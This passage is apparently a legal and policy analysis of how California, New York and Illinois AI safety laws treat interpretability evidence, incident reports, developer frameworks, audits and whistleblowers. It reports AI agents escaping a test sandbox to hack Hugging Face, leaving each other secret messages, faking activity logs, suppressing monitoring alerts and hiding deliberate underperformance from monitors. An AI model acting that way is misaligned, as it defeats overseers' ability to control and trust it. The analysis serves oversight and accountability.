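These summaries suit interpretability evidence better than incident reports do, because they cover risks rather than completed events. The disposition to deceive that did not count as an incident could be a central finding in such a summary. Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to write code, and its researchers find by steering that the model skips a required security check twice as often when they suppress its representation of being monitored. The model has not yet deceived anyone outside the experiment. But if the company relies on the result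 to assess whether the model might circumvent oversight, it must summarise that assessment for the state. The company could reasonably report the conclusion without mentioning the steering, since neither law specifies how much detail about methods a summary should include.

The company has more reason to be candid in the summary than in a system card, because competitors will not read it and an account of weaknesses in the company's monitoring cannot help an attacker if it stays confidential. New York must restrict access to authorised staff, much as California does, and both states exempt the summaries from public records requests. If the company never releases the model, the state could be the only outside party to learn what the researchers found.

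The two states differ on what officials may do with that knowledge. New York's law expressly permits DIGIT to send the summaries to other government bodies and requires it to consider sending them to the attorney general. DIGIT's annual report, due from 2028, may also include any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety. DIGIT could, for example, tell the public in general terms that several developers had found signs of concealed reasoning in models they used internally. In AGORA's copy of California's SB 53, the sharing provision covers incident reports and whistleblower reports but does not mention internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena criticise such restrictions because assessments of unreleased models are among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security.

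They also identify a perverse incentive. If a company must report only the assessments it carries out, and the law sets no minimum for an assessment, the company can report less by assessing less. Interpretability work is especially vulnerable to this. A company that never examines its internal models' activations has nothing about them to summarise, and its summary may look more reassuring than that of a company that examined them and found a problem. A large developer cannot easily abandon assessment altogether, because its framework must cover the risks of internal use, but it can choose to assess only behaviour.

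### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' cyberattack abilities in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped the environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. A California State Assembly paper for an August hearing describes this as an attempt to obtain the test answers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its models' part in it on 21 July.

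California did not treat the attack as reportable. Pho (2026) reported the state's response in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later added that the act is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

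The three kinds of incident that depend on harm clearly do not fit, since the attack caused no known injury and nothing near $1 billion in damage. It is less clear whether OpenAI's agents deceived their developer in the statutory sense. OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking ability inside a closed environment, not to make its agents deceive it, so Arnold and Llerena think this part of the definition is arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it reports that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

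When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody had reported publicly whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation for which OpenAI had given them access. The agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reports. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Faking an activity log closely fits the description of a deceptive technique against monitoring, so these findings, published after Snow had given the state's view, considerably strengthened the case that this was an incident.

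The remaining element is materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy. They reason that the attack had a limited cost and injured no one, so it falls far short of the mass harm the statute describes. But the definition requires increased risk, not harm. Large numbers of agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human supervision, and the definition of catastrophic risk lists both kinds of conduct. Reasonable officials could have found that sufficient, or could have decided that hundreds of agents looking for test answers are little evidence of how likely a billion-dollar disaster is.

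Anthropic disclosed later in July that its Claude models had also left their testing environments and broken into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that none of these events triggered SB 53. What Anthropic disclosed seems to fit the definition less well, because neither Engadget nor Mission Local describes the Claude models as deceiving Anthropic. The act's wording covers a model that edits its own log but not one that openly breaks into another company's systems, even though the break-in may be worse.

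There is no public record of an SB 53 filing for either company's incidents in these accounts, and confidentiality would make a precautionary filing hard to detect. KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over the attack under public nuisance and unfair competition law. OpenAI now wants the state to strengthen SB 53.

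If the attack had qualified, the two deadlines might have fallen on different dates. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test, and OpenAI could argue that it discovered the incident only when it made that connection. But OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. New York's wording was not yet in force, but under it the state could have asked whether OpenAI had already learned enough to reasonably believe an incident had occurred. The investigators did not settle this. Their work covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine the extent of the security failures or how well OpenAI had investigated and remedied them.

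The findings that Mission Local describes cover the agents' messages, their altered logs and their participation in the attack. This is good evidence of coordination and concealment, and would probably be enough to show that an agent used a deceptive technique. It is weaker evidence of why a particular agent joined in. An agent that read a message about the attack might have represented the plan as forbidden and gone ahead, or treated the message as a legitimate instruction. Its transcript could look much the same either way, but its activations might help distinguish the two, as Anthropic believed they did when it examined reckless actions by Mythos 5. Mission Local reports no such finding about the OpenAI agents. The investigators had also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so their report could not establish whether a monitor on activations would have caught the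 agents sooner.

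## Can a developer be held to what it publishes about interpretability?

Developers publish most of their interpretability findings voluntarily, but a voluntary statement can still expose a large developer to a penalty. If a large developer commits to an analysis in its framework, it must carry out that analysis. If it misrepresents the result in a way that matters to catastrophic risk, California's attorney general can sue. A company that only expresses interest in interpretability takes on far less legal risk. The attorney general's November 2026 suit against OpenAI shows that older laws can also apply to what a company publishes about safety.

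### How a statement becomes binding

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) contains two rules that can make a voluntary statement enforceable. A large developer must "implement" and "comply with" its published framework. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework, catastrophic risk from its models, or how it manages that risk. The duty to comply covers only commitments in the framework, while the rule on false statements also covers system cards, blog posts and interviews.

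The act does not define "materially". In other areas of law, a statement is usually material if it would matter to a reasonable person's judgement. Few readers would assess the risk differently if a company misreported which layer its deception probe reads, but many would if it claimed to run the probe on every conversation about pathogens and checked only one in a hundred.

A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company reports that its probe found no sign of deception, and later discovers that an error in the training data had made the probe unreliable. If it had tested the probe properly on new conversations, the defence would probably succeed. The defence would probably fail if its own researchers had warned before publication that the probe missed most unscripted lies. Even if the company's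 managers sincerely believed the result, it would be hard to call their statement reasonable.

This defence covers only statements. A company that promises in its framework to run a probe and then forgets has failed to comply, even if the mistake was honest. Good faith might still reduce the penalty, because the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, so a company that skipped a promised probe on four releases might have committed one violation or four. Large developers have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so California's maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

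Smaller frontier developers must not make false statements about catastrophic risk either. However, SB 53's penalty section covers only large developers, so the attorney general would need another law to penalise a smaller one.

### Two sentences a framework might contain

Suppose one large developer writes in its framework, "We will run interpretability analyses before deployment." Another writes, "We are exploring interpretability."

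The first company has promised to do something by a definite time. If it releases a new frontier model without any such analysis, it has broken its framework. If it then claims in the transparency report that it followed the framework, it has probably also made a false statement. But the promise does not specify a method, a minimum amount of work or what the company will do with the results. A researcher could run one probe on fifty conversations, find signs of deception and hand over the results, and the company could release the model the next day without breaking its promise.

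The company might also try to satisfy the promise by reading the model's chain of thought. The attorney general could reply that interpretability ordinarily means studying weights and activations, and a court would probably agree. The meaning of "deployment" is clearer. Under SB 53's definition, the promise doesn't cover a model that only the company's staff use.

The second company's description of its current research gives it little to comply with. The description would become false if the company closed its interpretability team and left the text unchanged, but the attorney general would still have to show that the inaccuracy was material. That would be difficult if nothing else in the framework depended on the research. It would be easier if the description appeared beside a claim that the company could detect deceptive models, because readers might take the research as support for that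 claim.

| What the company does | "We will run interpretability analyses before deployment" | "We are exploring interpretability" |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the analysis to meet a launch date | Breaks its framework | No breach |
| Runs a probe that misses half of known lies | Probably no breach, unless it presents the result as strong evidence | No breach, with the same exception |
| Finds signs of deception and releases the model anyway | No breach of this sentence, but it should summarise the result if the analysis was part of a risk assessment | The same |
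| Closes its interpretability team | Breaks its framework at the next release, unless it arranges the analysis another way or amends the framework first | The sentence becomes false, but perhaps not materially |

### Do the rules discourage firm promises?

A cautious lawyer would choose the second sentence, because both companies could do the same research but only the first would risk a penalty for missing a release. This is a drawback of making voluntary commitments enforceable, and it affects new methods most. A company knows roughly how long its behavioural tests take, but it may not know whether a probe that worked on one model will work on the next. It might therefore prefer not to promise a probe it may have to abandon.

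The lack of firm promises in current frameworks is weak evidence of this effect, because companies also have technical reasons not to commit to immature methods. From January 2027, New York's "in detail" wording will instead push developers to be more specific. California has some room to do the same. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail required in frameworks among the choices the state makes while implementing SB 53.

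Because developers can amend their frameworks, firm promises are less risky to make but also less reliable. Under SB 53, a large developer can change its framework at any time without the state's approval, as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. The law does not define an adequate justification, so "we no longer consider this method informative" might be enough.

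The 30 days run from the change, and the act does not require notice beforehand. Suppose the first company deletes its promise on 1 March, releases a model without an interpretability analysis on 2 March and publishes the amended framework on 31 March. On a literal reading of the act, it has complied. The attorney general could argue that the published framework binds the company until it publishes another, but the act evidently allows some changes to come before publication. A better argument is that the company left the old framework on its website for a month after it had stopped running the analyses described there. A careful company would avoid this problem by publishing the amendment before the release.

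An amendment also does not excuse an earlier breach. If the company releases the model on 2 March and deletes the promise on 3 March, it has still broken the framework that applied on the day of release.

Companies can draft a promise that is firm but realistic, such as "We run our deception probe before each release if it has passed our accuracy test on that model, and we state in the system card when we have not run it." This lets a company drop a probe that fails the test without amending its framework. It also gives the public a claim to check, because a company that reports no exception in its system card implies that it ran the probe.

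### The Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute under SB 53 concerned how to read a developer's own commitment. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the most capable agentic coding model to date. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan's Fortune article *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the watchdog group The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

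OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it also called the wording "ambiguous". It said the framework required the extra safeguards only if high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, citing proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

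OpenAI had explained its reading in the model's safety report. If that reading only clarified the framework, OpenAI did not need to amend it. If the reading added a condition that the framework lacked, it was arguably a material modification, which OpenAI should have published and justified as an amendment. A company can reasonably explain an unclear sentence, but if it could add exceptions in each safety report, the duty to comply with its framework would mean little.

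The good-faith defence would not settle the dispute either. It could protect OpenAI's statement that it was "confident in our compliance" if OpenAI's reading of the framework was reasonable. But if the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI would still have failed to comply.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, said that SB 53 sets a low floor because a company chooses its own plan and can change it. The dispute supports his point but also shows a limit to it, because OpenAI's commitment was fairly specific and an argument over one condition still left outsiders unable to establish whether the company had broken it. A framework that promised "interpretability analyses" without defining them would invite the same kind of argument.

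### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which concerns public nuisances. Neither the caption nor the complaint's introduction cites SB 53. The summary of his office's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public but does not mention SB 53 either.

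According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint contains one claim under each of the two laws. SB 53 could still matter to the unfair competition claim. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state can generally use a breach of another statute to prove its case. SB 53 also preserves remedies available under other laws. But SB 53's $1 million penalty would not apply to such a claim. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, which could still add up to a large sum because courts may count many separate violations.

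Some of the allegations closely resemble the duties in SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". This falls short of alleging that OpenAI broke its frontier AI framework, because a company can have internal policies that it never publishes and that SB 53 does not require it to follow. In the unfair competition claim, such a failure could help show that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading.

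The older laws give the state some practical advantages. SB 53 provides for penalties but doesn't expressly allow a court to order a developer to change how it tests models. Bonta is seeking such an order, along with the return of money or property gained through unfair competition. The Unfair Competition Law also covers statements that don't concern catastrophic risk, and the state generally doesn't have to prove that a company intended to deceive anyone. To win under SB 53, the state would have to identify a broken commitment in OpenAI's framework, a prohibited statement, or a missing document or report.

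The suit does not depend on evidence from model internals, but it could affect what companies say about them. If a company advertised that probes on its agents' activations would catch any escape attempt, but the probes covered only some agents, the state could challenge that claim as it could a claim about secure testing environments. Even a developer below SB 53's revenue threshold could face such a challenge. A scientific paper that accurately reported a probe's limits would carry much less risk than a sales page that promised protection.

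OpenAI rejects the state's account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

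Companies that report their own problems may worry about how prosecutors will use the reports. In the complaint, Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites OpenAI's finding, in a research report published a month later, that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that publishes bad results from a probe could likewise give the state evidence against its earlier, more confident statements. But hiding the results while continuing to make those statements would be riskier, because the company could no longer claim that it believed them in good faith.

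The state also has trouble getting information. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with some publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, though OpenAI did tell the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state struggles to establish what happened in known incidents, it would have even more trouble discovering that a company had skipped a promised interpretability probe, unless an insider came forward.

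### Would the law protect an interpretability researcher who reported a breach?

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, whom it calls "covered employees". Coverage depends on a person's responsibilities, not their methods. A researcher who runs a deception probe before each release to check whether a model might subvert its monitoring is almost certainly covered, because that kind of deception can be a critical safety incident. A researcher who studies how models represent French grammar is almost certainly not covered.

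Many interpretability researchers do work that falls between these examples. A researcher improving feature analysis in general might find a feature that activates whenever a model conceals its aims. She would have learned something important about the risk of an incident, but assessing that risk was not her job. If the company then asked her to investigate the finding, she could argue that assessing the risk had become her job. If her manager told her to drop it, her argument would be weaker, even though the public might need her report more.

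A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The act does not protect disclosures to journalists. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53's transparency provisions or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

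The danger test would be hard to meet with a probe score alone, because a probe can produce many false alarms. The violation test is easier to meet if the framework contains a firm promise. A researcher who knows that the company promised an analysis and released the model without one has a definite fact to report. If the company says in its framework only that it is exploring interpretability, the researcher may have only a worry about the model to report.

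An employee who is not covered still has some protection under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, a general whistleblower law for employees who report suspected violations of the law to a government agency or a superior. SB 53 confirms that this protection extends to employees outside its own definition who report violations of the act. The grammar researcher could therefore report a false statement about a probe. SB 53 also protects covered employees who report a serious danger that breaks no law, but she would have less protection if she made such a report.

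SB 53 prohibits retaliation for protected reports and contracts that prevent them. If a covered employee shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates on any investigation, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. Anonymity may not help much on a small interpretability team, where only two or three people might know about a particular result.

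These protections are narrower than some critics wanted. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to the bill restricted who qualified and weakened safeguards. The protections cover only employees, leaving out contractors and outside evaluators, who may also run probes on a company's models. In November 2026, a panel of experts convened by Governor Newsom recommended extending the protections to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of its Labor Law, already covers both groups.

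## Can auditors demand access to model internals?

California and New York give outside auditors no right to examine a frontier model, so auditors can see its weights or activations only if the developer agrees. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and these could involve a model's internals if the developer's own framework relies on them. California has begun to regulate auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. A state report of November 2026 recommends making independent testing compulsory.

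### The audits that SB 53 lost

SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but a developer that used none can report that. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists removing that requirement among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

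A summary of third-party involvement may reveal little about access. Suppose two companies each report that an outside laboratory checked a new model for signs of deception. One gave its laboratory three days of chat access, while the other let its laboratory train its own probes on the model's activations for two months. If the second laboratory found no signs of deception, that would be much better evidence than the same finding from the first, but both companies could write that "an independent evaluator contributed to our assessment of loss of control". The act's word "extent" supports asking for more detail. However, the Legislature deleted an express duty to publish how much time and access evaluators had, so a company could defend that one-sentence summary.

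State officials cannot easily make up for the missing audits. The Office of Emergency Services receives documents but no access to models, and the attorney general's powers are mainly useful once the state suspects a violation.

### What an audit in Illinois could reach

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. AEI groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, but unlike those two, SB 315 requires annual audits.

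An auditor can rely mostly on records to check whether a developer has followed its framework. If the developer promises that a committee will review each release, the auditor can read the minutes. Even a promise to run a deception probe before each release can be checked against the probe's dated logs and scores. The auditor needs the model's activations only to find out whether the probe works as the developer claims.

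Whether that matters to the audit depends on how the developer worded its framework. Suppose a company promises to use its probe only if the probe detects at least 90% of lies in a test on new conversations. The auditor could accept the company's figures or repeat the test. To repeat it, the auditor could write prompts that lead the model to make 200 new deceptive statements and 200 honest ones, have the company run the prompts, and receive the probe's score for each statement. If the probe detects 90% of such lies, it should catch about 180 of the 200, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or roughly 2 percentage points. If it caught only 120, the company's figure would clearly not hold for the auditor's prompts.

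A vaguer framework gives the auditor less to test. When OpenAI writes that it uses "the totality of available evidence", an auditor can confirm that OpenAI considered evidence, but cannot cite that wording to argue that the evidence should have included activations. If a framework relies entirely on behavioural tests, an auditor checking compliance with it has no reason to look inside the model. Such audits would therefore check the interpretability practices a developer has promised without making any practice compulsory, and would give the developer's lawyers another reason to avoid specific promises.

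An auditor with authority to judge whether a framework is adequate, and not only whether the company complies with it, could object that behavioural tests cannot rule out deliberate underperformance by the model. She could then ask to see the model's activations before accepting the company's conclusion about the model's capabilities. For interpretability, whether auditors can judge adequacy or only compliance matters more than how often they conduct audits.

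An Illinois audit could also expose a developer to liability in other states. A company that publishes a single framework for all three states would have made the same promises in California as in Illinois. If an Illinois auditor found that the company had skipped a promised probe, that finding would be evidence of a breach in California too.

### California's rules for auditors

Newsom signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 makes auditors register with the state, and SB 813 creates a voluntary, more demanding status for what it calls independent verification organisations. Mondaq explains that neither law requires a developer to obtain an audit.

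The registration rule applies to "covered" audits, which assess the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer or conduct one in California without registering. Some work on model internals would probably qualify. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so a developer that commits to using a probe in its framework needs that probe to comply with state law. An outside firm that checks the probe is then arguably conducting a covered audit. A university group that probes the same model to learn how it represents honesty is not conducting one.

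AB 1405 also requires audit reports to present the results with supporting documentation, state whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and describe the audit's limitations. A developer could still refuse to share activations, but the auditor would have good reason to record the refusal as a limitation. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

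SB 813 gives developers a modest incentive to volunteer for an audit. If somebody sues a company over harm from its model, the fact that the company obtained an audit under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq calls the meaning unclear but suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. A company that wants this benefit might allow deeper access, since a court could reasonably give less weight to an audit if the auditor only chatted with the model.

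To gain the new status, a verifier must show the state that it has expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing assessment methods. The state could use this process to favour organisations that can train probes or run steering experiments, but they would still need the developer's permission to use those methods. According to the California State Assembly's hearing paper, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to write standards for assessing models, including advanced standards that reflected "emerging best practices". The commission could eventually have specified when an assessment should use activations.

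The new system will start sooner than the Legislature planned. SB 813 gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to certify verifiers, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Newsom then signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. It directs the agency to publish criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and complete work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027.

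Newsom also used the order to seek advice on whether the state should require large developers to host verifiers inside their laboratories, and whether verifiers should check developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The order itself does not impose either requirement.

### What the November 2026 report recommends

The agency's answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, draws on advice from four outside experts. Newsom announced it on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Its central proposal would have the state set baseline standards for AI companies and require the companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

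Testing during training would be a considerable change, because SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a company releases a model. It would also suit interpretability, because a verifier with access to several saved versions of a model could look for when a tendency to deceive first appeared in training and compare the activations before and after.

According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report, licensed verifiers would turn the state's standards into test procedures and assess models continually. They would have "sufficient access to the models" and give regulators their unredacted findings.

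"Sufficient access" could mean different things depending on what a standard requires verifiers to establish. A verifier testing whether a model can help a novice culture a virus might need only a version that doesn't refuse. A verifier who must determine whether the model is concealing that ability has a strong argument for seeing its activations. Lawmakers could specify weights and activations in a bill, or leave the decision to whoever writes the standards.

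The report's proposal would also give the state more influence over that choice than Newsom contemplated in his order. He raised the possibility that verifiers would determine which standards were adequate, whereas under the proposal the state would set the standards and verifiers would design the tests.

The proposal on unredacted findings would matter even if verifiers never received deeper access, because SB 53 gives no state office an express right to see what a developer has redacted. Under the proposal, if a verifier learned that a company's deception probe missed one lie in ten, regulators would learn it too, even if the company had not published the figure.

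CalMatters lists further recommendations. The state would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical expertise. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development and show that they can shut a model down in an emergency. They would also have to report more kinds of incident, and to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days.

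In his order, Newsom had asked about adding a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those that large developers had recently reported. A definition that included them would probably cover the July attack on Hugging Face, which the state considered below the current threshold. But reports filed within 48 hours would seldom explain what happened inside the model.

The recommendations need legislation to take effect, and California's legislators could propose new bills from 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", though this is a weaker indication of the prospects for independent testing. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has won a seat in Congress and intends to introduce AI safety legislation there. Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the report for advancing the discussion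 of independent evaluation.

### What an auditor gains from access to internals

An auditor with black-box access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also includes the model's weights, activations or gradients. A gradient shows how a small change in one number, such as an input or a weight, would change the model's output. Auditors can use gradients to search systematically for a prompt that defeats a safeguard, rather than having to rely on trial and error.

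Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need white-box access to attack models effectively, interpret their behaviour and fine-tune them. Fine-tuning is useful when a model refuses dangerous questions. For example, OpenAI had to count Astra's refusals as correct answers when measuring its knowledge of biology. An auditor who could train away those refusals could measure that knowledge directly.

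| What the auditor wants to know | What outputs can show | What internals can add |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model help with a dangerous task? | A good estimate, if the model tries its best | Fine-tuning can remove refusals, and probes or steering may expose deliberate failure |
| Does the model behave well because it suspects a test? | Only the suspicions it expresses | Steering can weaken its representation of being in a test and measure the change in behaviour |
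| Does the developer's deception probe work? | Almost nothing | The auditor can test the probe on new statements |
| Did the developer run the probe before release? | Nothing; the auditor needs the company's records | Usually nothing that the records lack |

A 2025 experiment led by Anthropic researchers provides some direct evidence. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue the hidden aim of doing whatever it believed the systems that scored it in training would reward. Four teams that did not know the aim then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data discovered the aim, and the team that could only exchange messages with the model did not.

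That result supports giving auditors deeper access, but it does not show how much the weights contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data. One unsuccessful team is a very small sample. An auditor offered either the weights or the training data might sometimes do better to choose the data, which can reveal what training rewarded without interpreting activations.

Auditors also need enough time to use model internals. Steering might have helped Apollo Research tell how much of Astra's good behaviour was due to its suspicion that it was being tested. But finding a suitable steering direction and checking that using it did not damage other abilities could easily have taken longer than the three days Apollo had.

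### The security objection

Developers have a serious reason to guard their model weights. Anyone who copied them could run the model without the developer's monitoring, train away its refusals and share it, and the developer could not take it back. Storing a copy on an auditor's computers would give thieves another target, and a small research organisation is unlikely to have security as strong as a large developer's.

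Activations expose less than weights, but they are still sensitive. Their size and number reveal details of the model's design that competitors might want. An auditor might also identify a direction in the activations associated with refusals. If that direction leaked, it would help anyone who had stolen the weights suppress the model's refusals.

These risks justify limits on how auditors work, but they don't justify restricting auditors to model outputs. Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal safeguards, the simplest of which is to keep the weights on the developer's computers. The auditor can work at the developer's office or send code for the developer to run. In the deception probe test described above, the developer would give the auditor 400 scores. Steering requires more control over the model, but the auditor can specify the change and receive the resulting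 text without copying the weights.

This arrangement makes the auditor more dependent on the company, which could run her code on an older, better-behaved model or alter the scores before returning them. She can detect a substituted model using a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from all of a model's weights. Changing any weight would almost certainly change the hash, so if she watched the company compute it for both the tested model and the deployed one, she could confirm that they were the same. Altered scores are harder to detect from outside, which is an argument for placing auditors on site.

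Providing secure access also takes up the developer's staff time and can delay a release. A requirement could reduce this burden by limiting white-box work to conclusions that behavioural evidence cannot support, such as a finding that a model is not hiding a dangerous capability.

### What OpenAI's embedded assessors receive

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to place assessors inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive saved versions of models from different points in training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord, but no statute required it.

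Goodfire's assignment clearly involves model internals. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Goodfire will bring interpretability researchers into OpenAI to analyse models during training. ITPro adds that the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings. In that respect, Goodfire's role is closer to a technical adviser's than an auditor's.

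In a more conventional audit, a six-person team from Apollo will spend four months assessing four claims by OpenAI. Two of these are that models have not attempted subversion during internal use and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. The detection claim is especially important because Astra can hide deliberate underperformance from monitors. Apollo will publish two reports that include their limitations and any questions it could not assess.

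OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects those conclusions. Apollo cannot publish something it learned in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose that it declined.

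Critics consider the access too narrow. Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

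Talking to employees matters even when an assessor can see a model's activations. The researcher who built a probe may know that it failed on a kind of lie that never appeared in the official test, and a colleague may have complained about the failure on Slack. An assessor with only the probe and the test data might take months to find that weakness. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

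Outside evaluators also depend on the developer for much of what they can afford to do. The Next Web reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. Few organisations could have paid for the work themselves. METR did its analysis with a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. This does not make METR's findings wrong, and they were unflattering to OpenAI. But Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them.

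The November report recommends that California consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. An auditor who did not depend on the company for future contracts could more easily insist on seeing activations, or record that the company had refused.

AB 1405 addresses another conflict of interest by barring auditors from evaluating their own earlier work in a covered audit. They also may not assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. If Goodfire helped OpenAI build a monitor on activations, Goodfire could not later conduct a covered audit of that monitor. The rule protects independence, but it could leave California short of auditors, because the people best able to judge such a monitor may be the ones who helped build it.

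## Does federal policy require interpretability or only fund it?

No federal law or policy requires developers to study their models' internals or to disclose such work. The 2025 AI Action Plan calls for government agencies to support interpretability research, and the accord six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. Congress could impose duties, but the leading bill does not mention interpretability. As introduced in July 2026, it would also stop states from adding their own disclosure or audit duties.

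### What the AI Action Plan recommends

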